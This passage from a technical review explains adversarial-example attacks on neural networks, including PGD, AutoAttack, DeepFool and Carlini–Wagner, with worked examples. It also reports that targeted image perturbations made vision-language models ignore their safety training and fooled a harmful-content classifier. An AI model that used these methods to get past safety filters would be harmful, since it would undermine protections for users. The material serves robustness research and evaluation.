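The same thing can happen when the data vary slightly along the direction. In one of Tanay and Griffin's calculations, the variance along it is a millionth of the variance across the boundary. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes only 0.2% of the answers but cuts the boundary's distance from a typical image to roughly a sixth. They also found that strong regularisation (a penalty on complex solutions) kept the tilt small in support vector machines, while weak regularisation let the classifier overfit and tilt.

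Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and the case for overfitting as the explanation is weaker for deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that neither standard regularisation nor averaging twelve networks with different random starting weights gave significant protection. Averaging should have helped if each network's tilt arose by chance during its own training.

### Features that predict well but break easily

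A direction with little variation can also carry real information, so a classifier has good reason to rely on it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) based their explanation of adversarial examples on this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. A feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, where y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker applies the worst permitted perturbation to each image. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust.

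They analysed a simple model in which each class is a Gaussian cloud. In an example with made-up numbers, measurement A averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Measurement B averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.005. On its own, A gives the right answer 84% of the time and B gives it 98% of the time. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, so A gets a weight of 1 and B gets a weight of 400. A typical positive case scores 1 + 4 = 5. An attacker who lowers B by 0.02 takes 8 off the score and flips the answer. This can happen even though the classifier has not overfitted or made a mistake, because B is the best evidence available and a small change can reverse it.

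To test the idea on real images, Ilyas and colleagues took CIFAR-10 training images, perturbed each one until an ordinary network put it in a chosen wrong class, and labelled it with that class. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled. They trained a fresh network on it and tested that network on normal images with correct labels. It scored 63.3% when they had picked the wrong classes at random, and 43.7% when every class always mapped to the same wrong class, so that a network relying on the visible content would learn the wrong answers. Normal training gives 95.3%. If the perturbations were only quirks of the first network, the second should have done no better than chance, which is 10%.

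This is the clearest evidence that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help to classify real images. Neither linearity nor overfitting would predict it. It also helps to explain why one perturbation fools several networks, since networks with similar training data would pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that there might be other causes too, and cited Preetum Nakkiran's perturbations, which were designed to fool one network but not others and taught nothing useful to a network trained on them.

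Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments. The relabelled images gave 62.0% and 33.4%, and Nakkiran's kind gave 11.3% and 7.8%, which is about chance. To see how common each kind is, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts. If the perturbation barely changed the copies' outputs, they called the example an adversarial bug, meaning a flaw specific to one network. The table uses the loosest of their three cut-offs for this change.

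| Budget | Accuracy left | Share of successful attacks that were bugs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Bugs therefore dominate only at the smallest budgets, and at the usual 8/255 nearly every successful attack came from patterns that the copies shared. Training that favours solutions where the loss is flat cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but did not change how large a perturbation the shared patterns required. Crawford and colleagues caution that there is probably no sharp line between the two kinds, and that their measure depends on separately trained copies reaching similar decision boundaries.

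*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of the fragile patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network that reacts strongly to such a part would be easy to fool even though it had learned something real about dogs and cats.

### Accounts from 2025 and 2026

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) looked for the cause of adversarial examples inside the network. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. On normal images few features are active at once, so the overlaps cause little interference. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that their overlaps with one target feature add up. This is the same arithmetic as the sign step, applied to hidden features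 instead of pixels.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable, using small artificial networks that represent 100 features with only 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability rose with it, apart from one dip. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18, an image classifier, they could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, and they had to measure superposition indirectly. They fitted a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time, and found that it worked better on networks trained to resist attack. This fits their account, but nobody has yet reduced superposition in a real classifier and shown that this makes it more robust.

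*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains adversarial examples in terms of the set of images that a network confidently places in a class. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the dimension of that set was orders of magnitude higher than that of the natural images people see as belonging to the class. If an image can change in almost any direction and still be classified as "cat", it is less surprising that a dog picture is close to an image that the network classifies as "cat". Even highly robust networks had this mismatch, so it alone cannot explain why some networks resist attack better than others. The link between high dimension and vulnerability to attack rests partly on a simplified theoretical model.

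Several of these accounts could be true together. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the relabelling experiment works because perturbations contain overlapping mixtures of useful features, which would make superposition a mechanism behind Ilyas and colleagues' result rather than a competing explanation. The evidence is strongest for fragile but useful features at the usual perturbation budgets, while weaknesses specific to single networks matter more at smaller budgets. Near-linearity explains why an attacker can find both with so little computation. Gorton and Lewis write that no explanation is widely accepted.

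### Where one step fails

The dual-norm formula is exact only for infinitely small perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that for finite perturbations, the terms that the linear approximation omits may dominate. The first of these depends on how the gradient changes with the input, and it grows with the square of ε. Raising ε from their budget of 0.5% of the pixel range to 8/255 multiplies the linear term by about 6 and the squared term by about 39. A loss that looks linear within the smaller budget may therefore curve considerably within the larger one.

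With two pixels, suppose the loss changes by

δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ − 15δ₁δ₂

The gradient at the original image is (1, 0.2), so with ε = 0.1 FGSM raises both pixels by 0.1. Under the linear approximation, the loss should rise by 0.12, but the last term subtracts 0.15, so the loss falls by 0.03. Raising pixel 1 and lowering pixel 2 would have increased it by 0.23. FGSM moved to the wrong corner of the square because brightening pixel 1 reverses the effect of pixel 2, and the gradient at the starting point doesn't reflect this change.

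In many modern networks, each hidden unit outputs zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it, so the logits are made up of linear pieces. The linear approximation of the logits is exact within a piece, but a step that changes thousands of pixels at once can cross many boundaries between pieces, and the gradient changes at each one. Gorton and Lewis found that in the last stage of their ResNet-18, an unaltered photograph activated 126 features on average, an FGSM image 128, and an image from an attack with many steps 351. They suggest that repeated steps are better at exploiting the overlaps between features in the later layers.

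In the two-pixel example, the gradient after a small step of 0.02 on each pixel is (0.7, −0.1). The second entry is now negative, so the attacker should darken pixel 2. FGSM misses this change because it computes the gradient only once, at the original image. An attacker who takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one can adjust to such changes.

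## Maximising the loss inside a fixed budget

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for the highest loss within a fixed budget. The attacker takes many small gradient steps and moves the image back into the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. The method is called "descent" because optimisation problems are usually written as minimisation, and raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, trace the repeated sign step to Kurakin and colleagues in 2016. A year later, Mądry and colleagues ran it from random starting points and used it both to attack networks and to train them.

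### The procedure

1. Draw a random perturbation δ inside the ball, or start from the unaltered image.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add the best linear step for the norm, with a step size α in place of ε. For p = ∞ this is α sign(g).
4. If ‖δ‖ₚ now exceeds ε, replace δ with the nearest perturbation inside the ball. This is the projection.
5. Clip every pixel of x + δ to [0, 1].
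6. Return to step 2 until the allotted steps run out, and keep the image with the highest loss found on the way.
7. Start again from a new random δ. The attack succeeds if any run produces a wrong answer.

A two-pixel case shows what the repetition gains. Suppose the loss changes by

δ₁ + δ₂ − 10δ₂²

and the ∞-norm budget is 0.3. The gradient is (1, 1 − 20δ₂), which is (1, 1) at the original image. FGSM therefore raises both pixels by 0.3, and the loss falls from 0 to 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.30. An attacker who starts at the same point but takes steps of 0.05 does much better.

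| Steps taken | δ₁ | δ₂ | Change in loss | Gradient at this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.075 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.125 | (1, 0) |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.325 | (1, 0) |

After one step the gradient for pixel 2 is zero, so the attacker stops changing that pixel and keeps raising pixel 1. The sixth step brings the loss to 0.325, the highest value the budget allows. A seventh would take δ₁ to 0.35, and the projection would return it to 0.3.

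This loss has a single peak, but the loss of a deep network has many local maxima, which are points where every small permitted move lowers the loss. The one a run reaches depends on where it starts, so attacks use random starts and restarts. Mądry and colleagues measured the effect on an MNIST network they had trained to resist PGD, with ε = 0.3 and steps of 0.01.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
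| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

Part of the gain from 100 steps may come from letting pixels move farther. The allowed range for a pixel is 0.6 wide, and 40 steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.4, so a pixel that starts near one end cannot reach the other. On the CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8 levels, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 steps of 2 levels and 45.8% after 20 such steps.

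### Projecting back into the ball

The projection depends on the norm. The table applies each one to the perturbation (0.5, −0.3, 0.1) with ε = 0.4.

| Norm | Projection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| p = ∞ | Cut each entry off at −ε and ε | (0.40, −0.30, 0.10) |
| p = 2 | Multiply δ by ε / ‖δ‖₂ | (0.34, −0.20, 0.07) |
| p = 1 | Move each entry towards zero by λ, stopping at zero | (0.30, −0.10, 0) |

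For p = 1, λ is the number that makes the remaining changes add up to ε, which is 0.2 here. The attacker can find λ by sorting the n entries, which takes O(n log n) time. Small entries become exactly zero, so this projection tends to produce perturbations that change few pixels.

Projecting a perturbation onto the norm ball and then clipping to the pixel range can waste budget under the 1-norm, though not under the ∞-norm. Suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.4 and the proposed change is (0.5, 0.3). Projection onto the 1-norm ball gives (0.3, 0.1). The first pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches its maximum of 1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.1), which uses half the budget. The nearest perturbation to the proposed change that respects both limits is (0.1, 0.3), which uses all of it.

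In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein showed how to compute this exact projection, also in n log n time. They proved that projecting and then clipping never gives a larger 1-norm than the exact method and often gives a smaller one. The exact projection improved nearly every 1-norm attack they tried on two CIFAR-10 networks.

### Step size and momentum

A sign step stays the same length however close the attacker is to a maximum. With steps of 0.1 in the two-pixel case, pixel 2 alternates between 0 and 0.1, overshooting its best value of 0.05 each time, and the loss stays at 0.30.

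Momentum dampens such jumps by adding part of the last move to the new one. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combine three quarters of the new move with one quarter of the last. Pixel 2 first rises by 0.1, and its second move is then −0.075 + 0.025 = −0.05, which puts it exactly at 0.05. It does not stay there, because a quarter of that move carries over and the next full-sized step overshoots again. The attacker also has to shorten the steps for the pixel to settle.

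A well-chosen step size on one model can be a poor choice on another, and a tester who picks badly will report too much robustness. Croce and Hein also found that with a fixed step the loss soon levels off, so that a count of 1,000 steps can suggest a thoroughness that the search does not have. Their remedy is Auto-PGD, or APGD, in which the tester chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole ball, and checks progress at set points, which for a run of 100 steps fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, APGD halves the step size in either of two cases:

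- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss;
- the best loss has not improved since the last check, and the step size did not change there either.

After halving the step size, the search returns to the best point found so far. The run therefore begins with wide exploration and ends with fine local search.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 defended models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions were models whose defences degrade the gradient, and on all of those the extreme step size of 2ε worked best.

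The direction of the step can also be improved. Moving every pixel equally is best for a single step under the ∞-norm, but over many small steps it may move the most important pixels too little. Liu and Tsang (2020), in *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients*, divided the gradient by its largest entry, multiplied it by a whole number b and rounded the result, with a minimum move of one unit per pixel. With b = 200, their version of PGD cut the accuracy of a robust MNIST network from 92.56% to 92.17% in the worst of five runs. Gowal and colleagues preferred Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each pixel's step using its past gradients. Over a year of tests on four datasets, they never found the common combination of sign steps, cross-entropy and a fixed step size to be the best available.

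### Choosing what to maximise

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. Every term shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident, and some defences have looked strong only for that reason. The simplest alternative is to maximise the negative of the logit margin. But multiplying all the logits by a constant changes this loss and its gradient without changing any answer, so an extreme scale could still cause numerical trouble.

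Croce and Hein therefore divided the margin by another difference of logits. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where the maximum runs over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest of all the logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. If the logits are ten times as large, DLR is still −0.5, while the factor 1 − p_y in the cross-entropy gradient drops from 0.13 to about two billionths. DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the answer is right and becomes positive when it is wrong.

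The table gives the average accuracy left on the 43 models by the most successful fixed-step version of PGD and by APGD.

| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

On average, replacing cross-entropy gained over four percentage points, while the automatic step size gained at most one to two. The results varied between models. On one model, the margin loss left accuracy 21 points higher than DLR did, and it never beat DLR by more than 5 points on any model.

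The margin loss has another weakness, which Gowal and colleagues illustrate with a linear classifier. Suppose an attacker may change a single value by δ, where δ is between −0.3 and 0.3. One wrong class trails the true class by 0.4 − δ and another trails it by 0.5 + 2δ. At the original image, the first wrong class is closer, so following the gradient of the margin loss increases δ. At δ = 0.3 that class still trails by 0.1, and the attack fails. At δ = −0.3 the second class would have been ahead by 0.1. With a uniformly random start, about 56% of runs move to δ = 0.3 and fail.

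MultiTargeted, the attack proposed by Gowal and colleagues, gives each wrong class its own run and raises only that class's logit relative to the true one. If the logits are linear and the permitted set is convex, this always finds the best perturbation. On a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs for which a successful attack existed, and MultiTargeted succeeded on all of them. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and they constructed cases where ordinary PGD does better.

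An attacker can also switch losses within one run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) tested this on a CIFAR-10 network. The best single loss reduced accuracy to 46.62%, and a run that used the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses in turn reduced it to 44.50%. Combining only the margin and DLR losses gave no improvement, presumably because they are similar.

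Restarts from points that are far apart in pixel space may still produce similar model outputs. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) proposes using the first two steps of each run to make the model's outputs differ between restarts. With 20 restarts and the same total number of steps, this lowered accuracy more than uniformly random starts did on every model tested.

### Frank–Wolfe steps

The Frank–Wolfe method does away with projection. At each step the attacker finds the perturbation v in the whole ball that would be best if the loss were linear, which is the one-step solution at full size, and moves part of the way towards it:

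δ_new = (1 − γ)δ + γv

Both δ and v lie in the ball, and the ball is convex, so the new point also lies in it. A common choice for γ is 2/(k + 2), where k counts the steps from 0. In the two-pixel case, the first step goes to the FGSM corner at −0.30, but later steps are shorter and the fifth reaches 0.324.

This is most attractive for p = 1, where v changes a single pixel and projection takes the most computation. In December 2025, Korotkova and Katrutsa compared it with PGD on the CIFAR-10 classifier from their comparison of norms, a ResNet-56 with 94.37% accuracy on unperturbed images. The figures are for a 1-norm budget of 64/255 and ten steps.

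| Attack | Accuracy left | Values changed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.19% | 2,957 | 1.30 s |
| Frank–Wolfe | 92.08% | 2.8 | 0.013 s |
| Frank–Wolfe with momentum | 92.13% | 2.0 | 0.013 s |

Frank–Wolfe was stronger than PGD and about a hundred times faster, and momentum did not help. The PGD in this comparison spread its change over nearly every value, so its weakness probably comes more from its step direction than from projection. The comparison also omits the purpose-built 1-norm attack from *Mind the Box*. The budget is very small, and on a vision transformer five Frank–Wolfe steps lowered accuracy only from 97.28% to 97.21%. Korotkova and Katrutsa report 92.08% for ten steps, but all four accuracies in that row are identical to the ResNet-56 results, which suggests a copying error.

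The 1-norm attack in *Mind the Box* changes the step direction but keeps the projection. The ideal single step changes only about 24 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so progress over 100 steps would be slow. Croce and Hein therefore start by changing a fifth of the values at each step and reduce that number as the search continues. In a stronger version, they spend the first 30% of the steps in a ball with three times the allowed radius and the next 30% in one with twice the allowed radius, then project into the allowed ball for the rest. The best perturbations usually lie on the thin edges of the 1-norm ball, which are hard to land on directly, and the larger balls give the search more room to approach them.

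For other values of p, Duhme and colleagues used Auto-Frank–Wolfe, a method by Boreiko and colleagues. It works for any p above 1 and includes the pixel range when it computes v.

### AutoAttack

No single loss or search works best on every model, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, with the same settings for all models:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss, in one run;
- APGD with a targeted form of DLR, in nine runs aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes;
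- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed at the same nine classes;
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help, with 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Each run of the first three takes 100 steps. The combined accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack, because different attacks can succeed on different images. This happened on one CIFAR-10 model, where the best single attack left 31.19% accuracy and AutoAttack left 29.35%.

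The four attacks also fail on different models. Across the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, cross-entropy APGD was at worst 89 percentage points behind the best attack on the same model, Square Attack 70 and FAB 59. Targeted DLR was always within 12 points of the best attack, which makes it the most dependable of the four. Square Attack was usually the weakest on CIFAR-10 but the strongest on all nine MNIST models, even though it uses no gradients. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences rather than the strongest possible attack, and their re-examination of published defences shows the need for one.

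### Is PGD as strong as any first-order attack?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only a model's outputs and first derivatives, would find significantly better local maxima of the loss than PGD. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist every first-order attack. They compared this idea to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no adversary with realistic computing power can break it.

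Their main evidence came from restarts. For five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image fell in a narrow range with no outliers, both on ordinary networks and on networks trained against PGD. The runs reached different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss was lower between them. The PGD-trained networks also withstood other attacks at least as well as they withstood PGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46.8% after 30 steps with a margin loss and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD.

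The restarts show that repeating PGD gains little, which is narrower than the conjecture. All 100,000 runs used the same loss and the same kind of step, so any weakness in that method would affect them all. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist, and argued only that first-order methods would struggle to find them. The model can also give different answers on inputs with similar losses.

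Theoretical support for projected gradient ascent is limited. Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that it gets close to a local maximum in a reasonable number of steps. The proof covers a network with one hidden layer, random untrained weights, a squared-error loss and a small 2-norm budget. For an input with n values, the hidden layer must also have on the order of n^2.5 units, which is around half a billion for a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem also doesn't establish how the local maximum compares with the best one.

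Mądry and colleagues published their networks and invited people to attack them, so later researchers can test the conjecture directly. The published networks seem to differ slightly from those in the 2017 tables, since their accuracy on normal images is a little lower. The first row gives the robust accuracy reported before Croce and Hein's tests.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
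|---|---|---|
| Earlier reported figure | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 90.57% | 44.75% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 90.57% | 44.28% |
| Square Attack | 88.56% | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | 88.50% | 44.04% |
| MultiTargeted | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| PGD with tuned settings | 88.21% | – |

On CIFAR-10, stronger attacks lowered the measured robust accuracy by 3 percentage points over three years, so about one in sixteen of the images that had seemed safe was not. Most of that drop came from APGD, a version of PGD with better control of its steps, using the original cross-entropy loss. On MNIST, the lowest robust accuracy in the table came from PGD after Gowal and colleagues had tuned the optimiser, step size and loss. Liu and Tsang reduced accuracy to 88.32% with a more elaborate first-order attack and 100 restarts, compared with 89.49% for standard PGD with 50. For these networks, the conjecture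 roughly held for PGD as a family of methods, but not for the fixed 2017 procedure.

In the MNIST column, however, Square Attack, which has no access to gradients, beat both 100-step versions of APGD by two points. This undermines the practical conclusion that a model that survives a standard gradient attack will also survive weaker attackers. It does not contradict a conjecture about first-order attacks only, and tuned PGD later did better than Square Attack.

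The conjecture fails on some models with other defences. Croce and Hein tested one that had 89.48% accuracy against APGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.00% against APGD with the targeted DLR loss, although both attacks are first-order and search the same ball. Resistance to PGD with one loss is therefore good evidence of resistance to other first-order attacks only if the network's gradients remain informative, as they do in networks like those Mądry and colleagues studied.

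### PGD on vision-language models

The same procedure works on any model that takes an image and has a differentiable loss. A vision-language model answers written questions about pictures, and its loss measures how low a probability it assigns to a given answer. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (December 2025) attacked two such models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*. Both models have public weights and are well behind the strongest systems of 2026. The attacker could change only the image, within an ∞-norm budget. They used 500 questions from VQA v2, a standard test of visual question answering.

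| Budget | LLaVA accuracy | Drop | Llama accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | – | 42.8% | – |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 7.0 | 36.2% | 6.6 |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 8.4 | 33.0% | 9.8 |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 10.6 | 36.2% | 6.6 |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 20.0 | 37.4% | 5.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 36.0 | 31.4% | 10.2 |

The last Llama drop is relative to 41.6%, because Fox and colleagues had to repeat that run on a new sample.

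These drops are small next to those for undefended image classifiers, but they probably understate how vulnerable the models are. A larger ball contains every smaller one, so a thorough search can never do worse with a larger budget. But Llama lost 9.8 points at 8/255 and only 5.4 at 128/255. Sampling error of 3 to 4 points may explain some of this gap, and the rest would mean that the search missed stronger perturbations. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the picture with anything, even a blank, and LLaVA still scored 51.4%. Some of the questions must be easy to guess without the picture, and the scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer or was part of one.

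Fox and colleagues suggest that Llama is the more robust of the two because its accuracy fell less. This is hard to judge because Llama's accuracy started at 42.8%, well below the 75.2% Meta reports on the full test. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to their own set-up, such as the prompt format.

Earlier attacks did more damage by aiming at a particular output. In 2023, Bailey and colleagues used a targeted form of PGD on a LLaVA model, with budgets from 1/255 to 64/255, and made it produce text of their choosing or ignore its safety training in over 80% of attempts. In Meta's own tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that screens images and text for harmful content, PGD at 8/255 raised the rate of misclassified harmful content from 21% to 70%.

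## Finding the smallest perturbation that changes the answer

Unlike PGD, a minimum-norm attack has no preset budget. For a linear classifier, a formula gives the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. Attacks on deep networks either apply that formula repeatedly or use a search instead.

### Distance to a linear boundary

Suppose a classifier with two classes computes a score s(x) = w·x + b and picks the class by the sign of the score. To reach the boundary, the attacker needs w·δ = −s(x). By Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖ₚ, so

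‖δ‖ₚ ≥ |s(x)| / ‖w‖_q

The best linear step for the norm reaches this limit exactly, so the distance to the boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the dual norm of the weights. The table shows the result for weights (3, 4) and a score of 5, ignoring the pixel range.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of the weights | Distance | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 1 | (−0.6, −0.8) |
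| p = ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.71 | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| p = 1 | 4 | 1.25 | (0, −1.25) |

Multiplying w and b by 10 also multiplies the score by 10, but it leaves all three distances unchanged because the dual norm of w grows by the same factor. So a high score alone doesn't mean that the boundary is far away.

With more than two classes, the attacker divides the true class's lead over each wrong class by the dual norm of the difference between the two classes' weights, and takes the smallest result. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the runner-up. For example, if class B trails by 2 and its weight difference has a dual norm of 1, its boundary is 2 away. If class C trails by 3 and its weight difference has a dual norm of 6, its boundary is 0.5 away.

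### The L-BFGS penalty

The boundary of a deep network is curved, so no such formula exists. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the requirement that the model answer with a chosen class t by a penalty:

minimise c‖δ‖₂ + L(x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ in [0, 1]

They solved this with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and can keep each pixel within its range. A large c keeps the perturbation small but may leave the answer unchanged, so they repeated the search with different values of c. Because c multiplies the distance, the largest c that still changes the answer gives the closest adversarial example, although they describe looking for the smallest such c.

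For the linear classifier above with the cross-entropy loss, the choice of c affects both whether the search succeeds and how large the perturbation is. With c = 2.5, the image lands exactly on the boundary, at a distance of 1. With c = 3, the search stops at a distance of 0.92 and fails. With c = 0.1, it continues to 1.78 because the loss keeps falling after the answer has changed. Szegedy and colleagues note that the penalty method would be exact for convex losses but is only an approximation for neural networks.

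The perturbations were still small. For AlexNet, the root-mean-square change averaged 0.0065 per value across 64 photographs, or about 1.7 levels of an 8-bit image. On MNIST, a much stronger penalty on large weights during training raised the change needed to fool a linear classifier from 0.062 to 0.14 per pixel, but also raised the error on normal test digits from 7.4% to 20%.

### DeepFool

The attack in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) does not use the constant c. It treats the network as linear around the current image, takes the smallest step to a linear boundary, and repeats from the new point until the answer changes. Because the steps often converge to the boundary without crossing it, the attacker multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02. For other values of p, the dual norm replaces the 2-norm in the formula, as in the linear case.

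Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured each perturbation's 2-norm as a fraction of the image's own 2-norm.

| Network | DeepFool | L-BFGS penalty | One sign step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | – | 0.047 |

On the CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and the L-BFGS method took more than 50. The comparison of perturbation sizes puts the sign step at a disadvantage because it uses the 2-norm, while the sign step is suited to the ∞-norm. The sign step was also run with a single ε for all images in a dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

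DeepFool has no guarantee of finding the closest adversarial example. Suppose the score after a change to two pixels is

0.1 − δ₁ − 20δ₁δ₂

At the original image, only pixel 1 affects the score, so DeepFool moves to (0.1, 0), reaches the boundary, and stops at (0.102, 0) after the final multiplication. The closest point on the boundary is near (0.057, 0.037), at a distance of 0.068, so DeepFool's perturbation is about 1.5 times as long as necessary. At (0.1, 0) the gradient of the score is (−1, −2), so pixel 2 now affects the score more than pixel 1 does. An attacker who continued the search could increase pixel 2 and undo part of the change to pixel 1.

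### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the penalty method but replaced the cross-entropy loss. For a target class t, their 2-norm attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(max zᵢ − z_t, −κ)

where the inner maximum runs over every class except t. With κ = 0, f falls to zero when the target class draws level with the highest of the other logits and stays there. The only remaining pressure is then to shrink the perturbation. A positive κ makes the search continue until the target leads by κ, which gives an adversarial example that is more likely to fool other networks too.

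For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4), any c of 0.4 or more now gives the exact distance of 1, while a smaller c gives a distance of 2.5c, which is too short to change the answer. On a real network, a large c still does harm because the first steps reduce f as fast as possible, regardless of distance. In tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore used a binary search to find the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best they found for any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

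Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of the loss f, each with 20 rounds of binary search and 10,000 optimisation steps per round. For random target classes on MNIST, the average distortion was 3.47 with the logit difference and 4.35 with cross-entropy. The same difference between softmax probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. For one loss, the average gradient was about half a million times larger at the closest adversarial example than at the original image. If its weight c is large enough to start the search, that loss then overwhelms the distance term near the boundary.

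To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they optimised a new variable w for each pixel and set the pixel to (tanh(w) + 1)/2. For example, w = 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, and w = 1.10 gives 0.9. Every finite w gives a value in range, so the attacker can use any ordinary optimiser, such as Adam, without clipping. The change of variable mattered less than the choice of f. With the logit difference as f, clipping the pixels after every step gave an average distortion of 3.41, slightly better than the change of variable.

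The ∞-norm needs a different distance term because its gradient affects only the largest entry of δ. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, gradient descent shrinks the first change while the second grows, and then the reverse happens. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised each change by the amount it exceeded a threshold τ. They started with τ = 1 and reduced it by a tenth whenever all the changes fell below it.

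Their 2-norm attack found much closer adversarial examples than DeepFool did. For the easiest wrong class, the average 2-norm was 1.36 against 2.11 on MNIST and 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, it was 0.32 against 0.91. The ∞-norm version was little better than repeated sign steps with a search over ε, and the sign steps found smaller perturbations for the easiest class on CIFAR-10 (0.0078 against 0.0092). All three versions succeeded on every image, including on networks with defensive distillation, which had stopped earlier attacks.

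### Adjusting the budget during the search

The search over c makes the Carlini–Wagner attack slow. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, found that the best c on MNIST varied from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ between images, a factor of 65,536. Their attack, DDN, has no c and changes the budget itself at every step:

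1. Take a step of fixed length along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
2. If the image before the step already fooled the model, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the perturbation so that its 2-norm is exactly ε, then clip the pixels to their range.

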